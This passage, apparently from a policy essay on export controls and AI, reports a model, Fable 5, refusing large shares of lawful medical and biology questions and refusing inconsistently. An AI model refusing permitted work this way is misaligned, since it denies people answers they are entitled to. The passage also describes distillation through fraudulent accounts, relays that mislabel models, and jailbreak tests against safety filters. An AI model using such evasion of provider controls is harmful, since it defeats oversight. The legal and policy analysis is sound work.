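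Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Answers differed noticeably from the official ones at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large could arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so it is suggestive at best, and Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy. For identical requests, five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text used to calculate the bill) than the official service. The sample included only services with English interfaces that took cards or PayPal, so the results are weak evidence about sellers who serve mainly Chinese customers.

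If a reseller in Dubai answers someone in Tehran with an open-weight model that it labels as an American provider's model, the American provider has supplied nothing to that person. The provider therefore serves fewer people through resellers than the number who think they are using its restricted model.

### Copying a model through false accounts

Some customers of these networks want a model's answers so they can train their own model on them, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models, and the dispute is about companies distilling the models of competitors that have refused them access.

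In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. One resale network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

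OpenAI made a similar complaint. It said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and had used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot.

The US government has since adopted the companies' account. In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that Moonshot had used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

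The evidence of mass copying is fairly strong, since two competing companies and three agencies describe the same conduct. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development is less well supported. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek is also much smaller than its count for MiniMax, though both counts include only traffic that Anthropic detected on its own services.

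Some of the agencies' dates also conflict. They place DeepSeek's copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

### Beijing's reply and Washington's response

None of the three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's commerce ministry responded to the September advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

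The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic agrees, but this does not answer the accusation about false accounts. The ministry's legal argument is stronger, because the agencies mainly describe breaches of the American companies' terms of use. Ordinary answers about programming are not controlled technology, so collecting millions of them does not obviously violate the EAR.

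US officials have so far responded mostly with warnings. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes one such warning, a White House memo of 23 April. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese laboratory on the Entity List over distillation. A listing would not necessarily stop the copying, because the list restricts items subject to the EAR, and BIS has concluded in its opinions that remote use of a model is not subject to the EAR.

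Limits on computing power may have more effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

### The signs that alert a provider

A single request made for distillation can look harmless. Anthropic's figures average out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Distillation is easier to detect when the provider compares accounts. Anthropic looked for accounts that shared payment methods, sent requests in coordinated patterns, and asked for tens of thousands of variations on one narrow task. It also compared network addresses and request data, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors.

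The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions with usage out of proportion to their price, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. They also want providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to share what they find, because a campaign spread across several of them may look normal to each one.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less. This is riskier for honest customers, because a provider that misjudges one would be selling it worse answers without telling it. A refusal or suspension at least lets the customer appeal. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that do not degrade the service for legitimate customers. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a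 conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

All these signs identify the reseller's account, not the person behind it. One private user in Tehran among a reseller's thousands of customers would produce no pattern. The provider can close the account, which cuts off all the reseller's customers.

### Who is liable for a reseller's customers

Suppose a company in Dubai opens an account with the US provider and resells access to customers, one of whom is in Iran. As with the Istanbul homework application, the ban applies only if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the service is going to Iran. An unwitting provider is therefore in a better position than if it had served the Iranian user directly.

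OFAC penalised an American car-stereo company for sales to a distributor in Dubai. In *Epsilon Electronics v. Treasury* (2017), a federal appeals court held that OFAC did not have to prove that the goods reached Iran, as long as the company had reason to know that the distributor's market was Iran. The court sent part of the case back because OFAC had not properly addressed evidence that some later shipments were meant for sale in Dubai.

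The case concerned goods, but the same reasoning should apply to API access. A reseller that advertises in Persian and accepts payment in rials would give the provider reason to know, at least once its staff had seen the website. A general reseller with a few Iranian customers probably would not. If a provider has identified an account as a reseller from records it keeps to detect distillation, it can hardly claim it thought it was serving one company's programmers. It should then ask whom the reseller serves or close the account.

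The provider has less protection if the reseller itself is blocked. A provider that sells to a company half-owned by a blocked person can be liable even if it knew nothing about the owner, because OFAC's ban on dealing with blocked persons doesn't require knowledge. If the blocked person is only one of the reseller's customers, the provider's service still benefits that person indirectly. OFAC could treat this as a violation, but a provider that had screened the reseller and seen no warning signs would have a good case for leniency.

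The reseller can be liable too. A company that is not a US person is still prohibited from causing a US person to break the Iran rules, and a Dubai reseller that conceals its Iranian customers from an American provider violates this prohibition. OFAC can also put such a company on the SDN List. Enforcement will be much harder against an anonymous individual who runs a relay from a country that does not cooperate.

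Indirect access does not make a permitted use unlawful. If the person in Tehran uses the Dubai company to translate a letter, the licence for internet communications can cover the service, provided the other parties and the payment meet its conditions. The reseller may still be breaking the provider's terms, but that is a matter of contract.

EU law forbids both direct and indirect supply to the Moscow engineering company, so the Irish subsidiary may not sell through a Kazakh reseller that it knows serves that company. If the reseller deceived the subsidiary, the subsidiary can argue that it had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach. That argument would be much weaker if the reseller's usage rose sharply just after the subsidiary refused to serve the Moscow company.

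Using a relay can cause an export that the user may not expect. A relay has to read a request to forward it, and it reads the answer on the way back, as Wu and colleagues explain. If the engineer in California uses a relay in Hong Kong, any controlled turbine data in the answer goes to Hong Kong first. The provider has then made an ordinary export, whatever the engineer's nationality. If an American citizen pastes controlled drawings into the same relay, that is also an export, and the citizen is the exporter.

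## Models whose weights can be downloaded

A reseller depends on the provider's servers, so the provider can cut it off by closing an account. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that power. Anyone can copy the file, run it on their own machines and pass it on, and the publisher usually does not know who they are. It cannot screen their requests or withdraw their copies.

Weights can also spread beyond the developer's control after a limited release. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had put the files on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could do little more than ask websites to remove copies.

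The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives two reasons to worry about people obtaining a model's weights. Someone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with weapons, and a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of all the model's capabilities.

### When weights count as published

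The exclusion for published information, which lets a model quote a textbook to a foreign reader, also covers published software, as long as nothing restricts its further dissemination. Weights that anyone can download and copy easily meet this test. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* makes exceptions for certain encryption software and certain firearms files, but neither exception covers the weights of an ordinary language model.

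A model's licence can affect whether it counts as published, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's analysis. Open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone pass on copies, so models under them are clearly published. Meta's licences for later Llama models also allow redistribution but forbid certain uses, including military ones. Those bans probably don't stop the models from counting as published, because the test concerns dissemination. A model is not published if its developer approves each applicant and forbids them to share the weights.

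A licence clause that forbids users to pass the weights to anyone in Iran is meant to help with sanctions, but it restricts further dissemination, so on a literal reading the weights do not count as published. It would be strange for BIS to penalise a company for such a clause. Still, a publisher can avoid the problem by requiring users to obey the law and not listing people who may not receive copies.

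Weights that people can download only after logging in and getting approval would probably fail the stricter British test because of its rule on passwords.

The exclusion also protects weights only once they are public. Until then, a US company's weights are subject to the EAR, and BIS could try to stop a release with an is-informed letter like the one it sent Anthropic. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, BIS could not have recalled them with a letter three days later. A letter sent before a release would raise a free-speech question, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights are a harder case because people don't write them and can't read them, and no court seems to have decided whether the First Amendment protects them.

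### The 2025 rule on closed weights

BIS issued the first US controls specifically on model weights in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including operations used in fine-tuning. An operation is a single arithmetical step, such as one multiplication. The entry did not necessarily cover a model's code.

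BIS used training computation as a proxy for ability because models trained with more computation generally perform better. It did not control models below its threshold because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered alternatives, so a control would not have worked. For models above the threshold, it required a licence for every destination and presumed it would refuse applications.

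An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places, provided the recipient took specified security measures. A US provider could have used it to copy weights to its own servers in Ireland. The rule added no restrictions on using a model through an API, so a foreign customer could keep sending questions to a model whose weights could not leave the country without a licence.

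BIS left open weights uncontrolled "for now". It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of openness, such as letting small companies build translation tools and outside researchers test models for dangers, outweighed the risks.

Two further provisions depended on which models were already public. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry did not cover a closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced open model. If someone had published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the entry would no longer have covered a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26. A company that built on an open model and kept the result private needed a licence to export it only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the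 computation used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. In the example, that limit would have been 10^26 operations.

This was a sensible way to avoid controlling what foreigners could already download, but it compared models by training computation rather than ability. An open model that matched the best closed models with a tenth of the training computation would not have loosened the control.

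### Whether the rule still applies

ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, is no longer on the Commerce Control List. BIS formally rescinded the January 2025 rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips, and Morrison Foerster lists the entry among the parts removed.

Older sources disagree about the rule's status, partly because Commerce described its action in two ways. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, Commerce issued a press release telling enforcement staff to ignore the rule. Commerce wrote in the web version that it had "announced" a rescission, and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. The text of the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months.

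The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the press release at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, concluded that the January 2025 rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished rescinding it, and that the policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. By GAO's reasoning, the control on weights was still binding that summer, although Commerce was not enforcing it.

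A penalty seems very unlikely for companies that sent closed weights abroad without a licence between May 2025 and November 2026. The law firm Pillsbury warned before the rescission that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. But BIS now says that it never enforced the rule, and a company could cite the press release in its defence.

Closed weights are still subject to the EAR as American technology or software. A US provider can normally copy them to Ireland without a licence, but would need one to send them to Iran or to many companies on the Entity List.

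### What remains regulated after release

Publishing a model's weights removes them from the scope of the EAR, but services that use those weights can still be prohibited, even if the customer could download them for free. If an American cloud company runs an open-weight model for customers in Tehran, OFAC's ban on services to Iran applies as it would to a closed model, and so does the licence for translation. The EU's ban on AI services likewise covers hosting a model for a Russian company and renting it the computers to run one.

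Fine-tuning and support raise the same problem. A consultant in Chicago may publish a guide to adapting an open model, but needs authorisation to adapt one for a factory in Isfahan, Iran. The US rule against supporting weapons programmes applies even when the software is freely available.

The Entity List restricts only items subject to the EAR, so a listed Chinese company may lawfully download published American weights. But the publisher would probably need a licence to send the company a private, improved version or unpublished instructions for running the model.

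OFAC has no general exclusion for published software, so a company that posts weights publicly has to consider that some people in Iran will download them. It can argue more strongly than a chatbot provider that the exemption for informational materials applies, because the weights already exist in full, but OFAC might still regard them as software rather than information. The closest official guidance concerns Tornado Cash, a service for disguising cryptocurrency transfers that OFAC sanctioned in 2022. OFAC said that Americans could copy Tornado Cash's open-source code and put it online for others to view. That is encouraging for publishers, but the guidance may not extend to weights, which people download to use.

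Licence terms add little protection. A publisher can forbid use by sanctioned persons, but it must enforce that term itself, against someone it may be unable to identify in a country whose courts may not help. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled, because an automated process produces them.

For the four users, an open model removes most of the obstacles:

- **The person in Tehran** can translate the letter with a small model on a laptop, and no company supplies a service at that moment.
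- **The Moscow company** can build a downloaded model into its design software, but companies in the EU may not rent it the computing power.
- **The Singapore company** can use any open model regardless of who owns its parent. It would need a licence to import advanced chips.
- **The engineer in California** can ask a model on a home computer about the turbine part. No provider releases anything to the engineer, so there seems to be no deemed export. If the answer contains controlled technology that is not published, emailing it abroad would be an export, and the engineer would be the exporter.

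No regulator seems to have confirmed that last reading. It follows from the EAR's definition of a release, which requires someone to reveal the technology to someone else.

### Restrictions on download sites

Most developers get weights from Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models from thousands of publishers. Publishers can gate a model, requiring users to log in, give details such as their country and sometimes wait for approval. Meta has done this for Llama. But a user with access can upload a modified copy elsewhere on the site without a gate, so gates mostly delay people and record the names of those who download from the publisher's page.

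Sites can also apply to OFAC for a licence to serve users in sanctioned places. GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019 but kept public projects available there. In January 2021 it announced that OFAC had given it a licence to restore full service to Iranian developers. Few AI providers would see enough business in Iran to apply for a similar licence.

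Some restrictions are unrelated to American sanctions. Hugging Face has been inaccessible from mainland China since 2023, and developers there use mirror sites or ModelScope, Alibaba's similar service. Meta's terms for the Llama 4 models, which accept images as well as text, withhold the licence from people and companies based in the EU. A determined user can still get the weights from any accessible copy.

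### Military users of open weights

Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that Chinese researchers had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which are under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, described it in a June 2024 paper. They fine-tuned the model to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions for military decision-makers. They claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

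Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also called the role of a single outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was spending on AI.

Meta was probably right to play down the model's military value. The ChatBIT team had fine-tuned it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, and the paper did not show that anyone had put it into service. But a licence can do little to stop such use once the weights have been downloaded. Meta learned of the use from published papers and could not cut off access by closing an account. A few days later, Meta said it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, which its policy had also forbidden.

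The Chinese military has since had less reason to use American weights. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown an autonomous military vehicle running on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. An American ban on publishing weights would not have prevented that.

### How much the gap between open and closed models matters

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. The US government has no control over their release, so the case for restricting access to American models depends partly on how much that lag matters.

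Downloadable models have made access controls nearly pointless for everyday work. The Moscow company needs a good design assistant, and a model a few months behind the best will often do. BIS accepted the same reasoning in 2025, when it declined to control weights that foreigners could already obtain. Refusing the company still puts it at a disadvantage, though, because the largest open models need expensive hardware and people who can run them. Sanctions also aim to deny services and revenue, so a provider cannot defend an unlawful sale by showing that a free alternative existed.

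The other response is that a few months can matter a lot when a model can find flaws in software. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a certain kind of flaw in March and open models catch up in October. If only trusted defenders can use the closed model, they have seven months to repair their systems before attackers have an equally good tool. BIS made a broader version of this argument in 2025, when it said controls would allow time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before its weights spread.

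Giving defenders time is a good reason to restrict the newest models with strong cyber abilities, as long as the defenders use it. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a student who wants help with an essay, or to keep an older model from a whole country after open models have caught up.

The size of the gap may depend on access controls. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5, as three US agencies say, some of what foreign open models can do came from American models through accounts that should not have existed. Stopping that copying might widen the gap, but nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much.

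## Blocking controlled information in a model's answers

The provider of a hosted model can block an answer before it leaves its servers, which is impossible for anyone who has published a model's weights and has no control over the copies other people run. A filter on those servers could let the engineer in California read a textbook explanation of turbine cooling but withhold the controlled casting conditions. Whether this works depends on how well software can recognise controlled information and how many lawful answers the provider is willing to block along with it.

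### The Law Reform Institute's test

The Law Reform Institute, a US legal research organisation, tested whether public AI models produce controlled information. According to Just Security, it worked with an expert who had analysed for the State Department which items fall under the ITAR. They asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of the US Munitions List, the ITAR's list of defence articles. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

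The test shows that a provider cannot assume its model won't give out controlled information, but it does not measure how often this happens. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone evade the ITAR, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. Nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they were right, and the judgment that they were controlled was an expert's opinion, not a State Department ruling.

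Other limits mean the tests may understate what users can obtain. The testers did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user would probably have obtained more. They also finished the work by 2025, and models have become much more capable since.

### Three judgements in one filter

To decide correctly whether to send an answer, a filter has to make three separate judgements.

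- **Is the content controlled?** Often only the part "required" for a listed characteristic is, so a single temperature or tolerance can decide the matter. *Just Security* says that an expert typically needs hours to classify technical information.
- **Is it already public?** A match on a public website is good evidence that it is, but a passage with no match may still be in a library book.
- **Who is asking, and from where?** The need for a licence can turn on this, but the filter knows only what the account shows, and users can lie.

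Lawyers disagree about whether a model creates controlled information when it combines public facts. *Just Security* argues that the combination can be new, controlled information. Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024) accepts that a model could in theory produce something new and controlled, but argues that controlling a mere compilation, which a person could have put together from public sources, would go well beyond existing BIS guidance. A provider has to choose one of these views when it sets its filter. The stricter view blocks far more answers, since most technical answers rearrange public facts.

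A filter has to judge whether the content is controlled, whether it is already published, and whether the user is a foreign person. If it made each judgement correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right in only about 86 per cent of cases. A provider can avoid the last two judgements by treating every user as a foreign person and every answer as unpublished, but the filter then withholds a good deal that the law allows.

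### How well models classify under export rules

Language models are getting better at commodity classification, which means finding an item's entry on a control list. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* tested Claude Opus 4.8 in mid-2026, giving it some example questions and a tool for looking up US regulations. The model identified an Nvidia accelerator board from a picture alone. It recognised a controlled chip-making machine by name even though a researcher had mistyped the model number. It also used hints, noting in one case that the figures in the question matched the thresholds in a particular entry.

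IAPS calls the results promising but gives no accuracy rate, and it wants tests with realistic paperwork. Products are also easier to classify than conversations because they come with names and data sheets. An answer about heat treatment, for example, may not mention any product.

In a 2025 University of Liverpool study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues asked two models whether British research projects needed export-control review and compared the answers with a compliance officer's. GPT-4o agreed with the officer 73 per cent of the time when asked a simple question. Giving it the UK control list made no real difference, but a step-by-step prompt based on the officer's procedure raised agreement to 86 per cent.

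The published percentages are consistent with a set of 43 clear cases, 16 of them controlled. If so, GPT-4o with the better prompt caught 14 of the 16 and wrongly flagged four of the other 27. The sample is very small, and the officer helped refine the prompt by reviewing the model's answers, apparently on the same projects, so the model could do worse on new ones.

The researchers also changed the partners on one project without changing its technical description. Both models switched from "not controlled" to "controlled" when the researchers added King Saud University in Saudi Arabia, but not when they added the University of Amsterdam. The researchers treat this as bias. The destination affects whether an exporter needs a licence, so a model should give it some weight, but a new partner does not change what the technology is. A filter that confuses the destination with the technology would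 refuse to give harmless answers to people from certain countries.

Classifiers that sort documents by sensitivity look more accurate. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) reports 95.0 per cent accuracy on 1,000 synthetic documents, against 75.4 to 79.9 per cent for commercial models. The categories draw partly on the ITAR and include military and weapons documents, but they are broad, such as "financial" or "confidential". A second test on real documents reached 93.8 per cent, but it included no confidential ones. The untuned model was much less accurate with finer categories. It chose the right one of seven categories 86.3 per cent of the time but the right one of 51 subcategories only 19.0 per cent of the time, and export lists are much finer than that.

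A classifier can also score well by relying on the wrong clues. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, sorted leaked US diplomatic cables into sensitive and non-sensitive. Many cables still carried traces of their official classification in the text. With these removed, the best model was 89.14 per cent accurate. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) reports that, on the same cables, a simple word-counting classifier lost nearly 13 points of accuracy once the traces were gone. A chatbot's answer carries no such markings, so a filter trained on marked company documents could do much worse in use than in testing.

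### Safety filters in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity

Providers already filter model answers on some dangerous subjects, and these filters are the closest existing test of blocking controlled information. However, they are designed to prevent help with weapons and attacks, whether or not a regulation controls the information.

In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters meant to stop its model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using 10,000 synthetic prompts written to get past the model's safeguards. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. These are good results, but they cover a narrow subject, and Anthropic chose both the rules and the test.

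Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 in June, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It judged that the model could significantly help someone trying to make weapons, and that waiting for a more precise filter would delay the release by weeks or months.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused lawful questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4 per cent of a set of medical exam questions and 99.4 per cent of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4 per cent of the questions in any text benchmark. Most of the exam questions Fable 5 refused were about basic science, such as how a receptor works. Its refusals were also inconsistent. It answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder,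 and refused a third. Rewording the rare-disease prompt got answers to only 9.3 per cent of the refused cases.

On 7 August Anthropic released a retrained filter, after rewriting the rules that define harmless biology, asking experts to comment, and training the filter on new examples. In the company's own tests, biology questions triggered the new filter about 85 per cent less often. Anthropic says the filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests but gives no detection rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether it misses more of them than the old one did.

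*BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three models without this filter refused toxins and benign sequences when asked to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4 per cent of the toxins and 6.6 per cent of the benign sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 and 37.6 per cent respectively, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of either. A refusal does not prove that the model recognised a toxin. Benign sequences are also much harder to tell from hazards than everyday questions are, so these rates would overstate wrongful refusals in general traffic.

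In cybersecurity, the filter that Anthropic trained after the June dispute stops nearly all uses of the reported bypass, but that result doesn't show how well it would stop other methods. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises about 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per coding session. Part of that reduction comes from Anthropic now letting the model search for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them.

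### A hundred controlled answers in a hundred million

Even a much better filter would block far more lawful answers than controlled ones, because controlled answers are probably rare. Checks on users have the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 100 million answers, of which 100 contain controlled technology. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the controlled answers and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones would stop 95 controlled answers and about 100,000 lawful ones. Only about one in 1,050 blocked answers would be controlled, and five controlled answers would still get through.

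The provider can adjust the filter, but every gain in detection costs more than the last.

| Setting (invented) | Controlled answers stopped, of 100 | Lawful answers blocked | Lawful answers blocked for each controlled one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.01% | 80 | 10,000 | 125 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 95 | 100,000 | 1,050 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 99 | 1,000,000 | 10,100 |

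Moving from the middle setting to the strictest stops four more controlled answers and blocks 900,000 more lawful ones.

People could review the answers the filter blocks, but at two hours each, the middle setting would require more than 100 specialists working for a year. IAPS similarly argues that checking a commodity classification takes as much effort as producing it, so human review saves no labour.

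A second automatic filter would be cheaper. If it checked only the answers the first had blocked, and had the same error rates, 90 controlled answers and about 100 lawful ones would stay blocked. These figures assume that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which they probably would not, because a lawful answer that one wrongly blocks is likely to be wrongly blocked by the other.

The arithmetic also depends heavily on the guess that 100 answers are controlled. If the real number were 10,000, the middle setting would block about ten lawful answers for each controlled one, which many providers might accept. The Law Reform Institute did not try to measure the real number, and no provider seems to have published one.

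### Information assembled over many questions

A user can also collect controlled information in pieces across several answers. Someone might ask about alloys in general, then about cooling, then about why certain parts crack, and get a textbook-level reply each time. With some skill, they might combine the replies into a process that no textbook describes.

A filter that checks each answer separately has little evidence to judge from. If it had a 1 per cent chance of flagging each of 20 such questions, it would have about an 18 per cent chance of flagging at least one. Raising the chance for each question to 10 per cent would raise the total to about 88 per cent. But the filter would then also interrupt one in ten ordinary engineering questions of the same kind, so a student asking many of them while revising for an exam would be interrupted often.

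A filter works better if it reads the whole conversation, because it can detect where the questions are heading. This helps less if the user starts new conversations or uses several accounts. If some of the questions go to another company's model, or to a downloaded one that has no filter, no provider has enough of them to recognise the pattern.

The law is unclear here too. If one provider gave one person all 20 answers, BIS could reasonably treat them as a single release in instalments, as it might if a consultant dictated a drawing over 20 phone calls. If four companies each supplied five harmless answers, it is hard to say that any of them released controlled technology.

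### Narrow lists of dangerous subjects

*Just Security* recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive subjects, setting strict expectations for them and more flexible ones for ordinary dual-use technology. It also recommends that officials consider whether foreign models can already supply the same information.

Filtering only the most sensitive subjects would block far fewer lawful answers. Suppose that one million of the 100 million answers concern these subjects, and that they include 60 of the 100 controlled answers. The same filter would then stop 57 controlled answers and wrongly block about 1,000 lawful ones. It would miss all 40 controlled answers on other subjects, but the provider would have chosen which subjects to leave unfiltered.

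Some providers have drawn up narrow lists for their own reasons. In July 2026 Anthropic described four categories of cybersecurity work. It always aims to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and aims to allow benign ones, such as debugging. The other two categories are high-risk work, such as writing exploits, and low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. The company blocks the high-risk work and much of the low-risk work, although security professionals do both every day.

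Filters designed to prevent harm do not cover the same information as export law. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's filters screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI model engineering. A question about a civil turbine fits none of these categories, so the engineer in California could probably have received controlled details without triggering the filters. The same filters blocked medical questions that no export rule covers.

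Anthropic passes many blocked requests to a less capable model, which makes sense if the aim is to withhold unusual abilities but does not fit export law. Export controls apply to information regardless of which model wrote it, and in the Law Reform Institute's test every model produced some information that was probably controlled.

Steptoe mentions that, before any filtering, providers can also curate the training data and train the model to forget certain concepts, a technique known as concept erasure. Leaving controlled documents out of the training data is sensible because models sometimes repeat what they learned, but a model may still work out a controlled detail from material that was never controlled.

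### Verified access for professionals

When the content of a request doesn't settle whether a model should answer it, the requester's identity often does. Anthropic makes this point about high-risk security work, where the same request may come from a hired tester or a criminal. Its Cyber Verification Program gives vetted defenders access to certain models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic also developed a similar programme for life scientists with the US government, which offers Mythos 5.1 with filters adapted to professional research.

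Checking a biologist's employer and qualifications is not enough to comply with export controls, because neither shows citizenship. At release, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, but an American laboratory may well have foreign staff whose access to controlled answers would be a deemed export.

A provider could build export checks into such a programme. It would confirm each user's citizenship or residence status, work out which subjects need a licence for the user's country, and apply for licences where enough customers need them. The engineer in California might then get the turbine data lawfully, after a wait. This would suit aerospace companies, which already keep such records about their staff, but it makes little sense for the public, most of whom will never ask for anything controlled.

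### Logs and later review

A provider can also keep records and look for patterns afterwards. This is the most promising way to detect users assembling controlled information in pieces, because a reviewer can compare weeks of questions across many accounts. Later review can also be slower and more careful than a filter that has to decide while the user waits.

Once a model's answer has described a controlled process to a reader in Moscow, the export has happened and the provider cannot recall the answer. It can only close the account and deal with the consequences. Keeping records also makes it harder for the provider to plead ignorance. The weapons rules depend on what a provider knows, so one whose logs contain evidence of a customer designing a missile part is in a much worse position than one that never looked.

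Customers also object to logging. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, so some independent evaluators withheld their test questions. With Fable 5.1, the company announced a system in which business customers store the records in their own cloud accounts and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects trade secrets, but if the customer's own staff are extracting controlled data, the customer may not be the right party to review the records.

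### Safety testing under export rules

Filters and the models behind them need testing, which means asking for exactly the information that the law controls. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how such testing can put otherwise lawful safety work in breach of export rules.

Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign. If a Canadian tester in San Francisco gets a model to explain how to produce a listed toxin, or reads a colleague's report of such an answer, the company may have made a deemed export. A licence can take a month or more, but companies try to finish their evaluations in weeks. A company without a licence can delay the release, keep foreign experts off the team, or go ahead and take the legal risk. Excluding foreign experts weakens the test, and Steptoe warns that restricting jobs solely by citizenship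 or national origin can break anti-discrimination law.

Under the EAR, certain biological technology needs no licence for members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. BIS can also approve repeated transfers to named people over several years. The ITAR are much stricter. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude information on biological agents, so even a British tester needs authorisation.

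American testers have a different worry, the rule that bars US persons from supporting weapons programmes. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should not count as support, which seems right because a test meant to prevent misuse does not assist such a programme. But BIS had not confirmed this, and few researchers want to rely on an unwritten exception to a criminal statute.

Training a filter requires many labelled examples of what to block, and some of those examples may be controlled. Companies often use people abroad to label data, so sending them those examples could count as an export.

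### Missing guidance and proposed safe harbours

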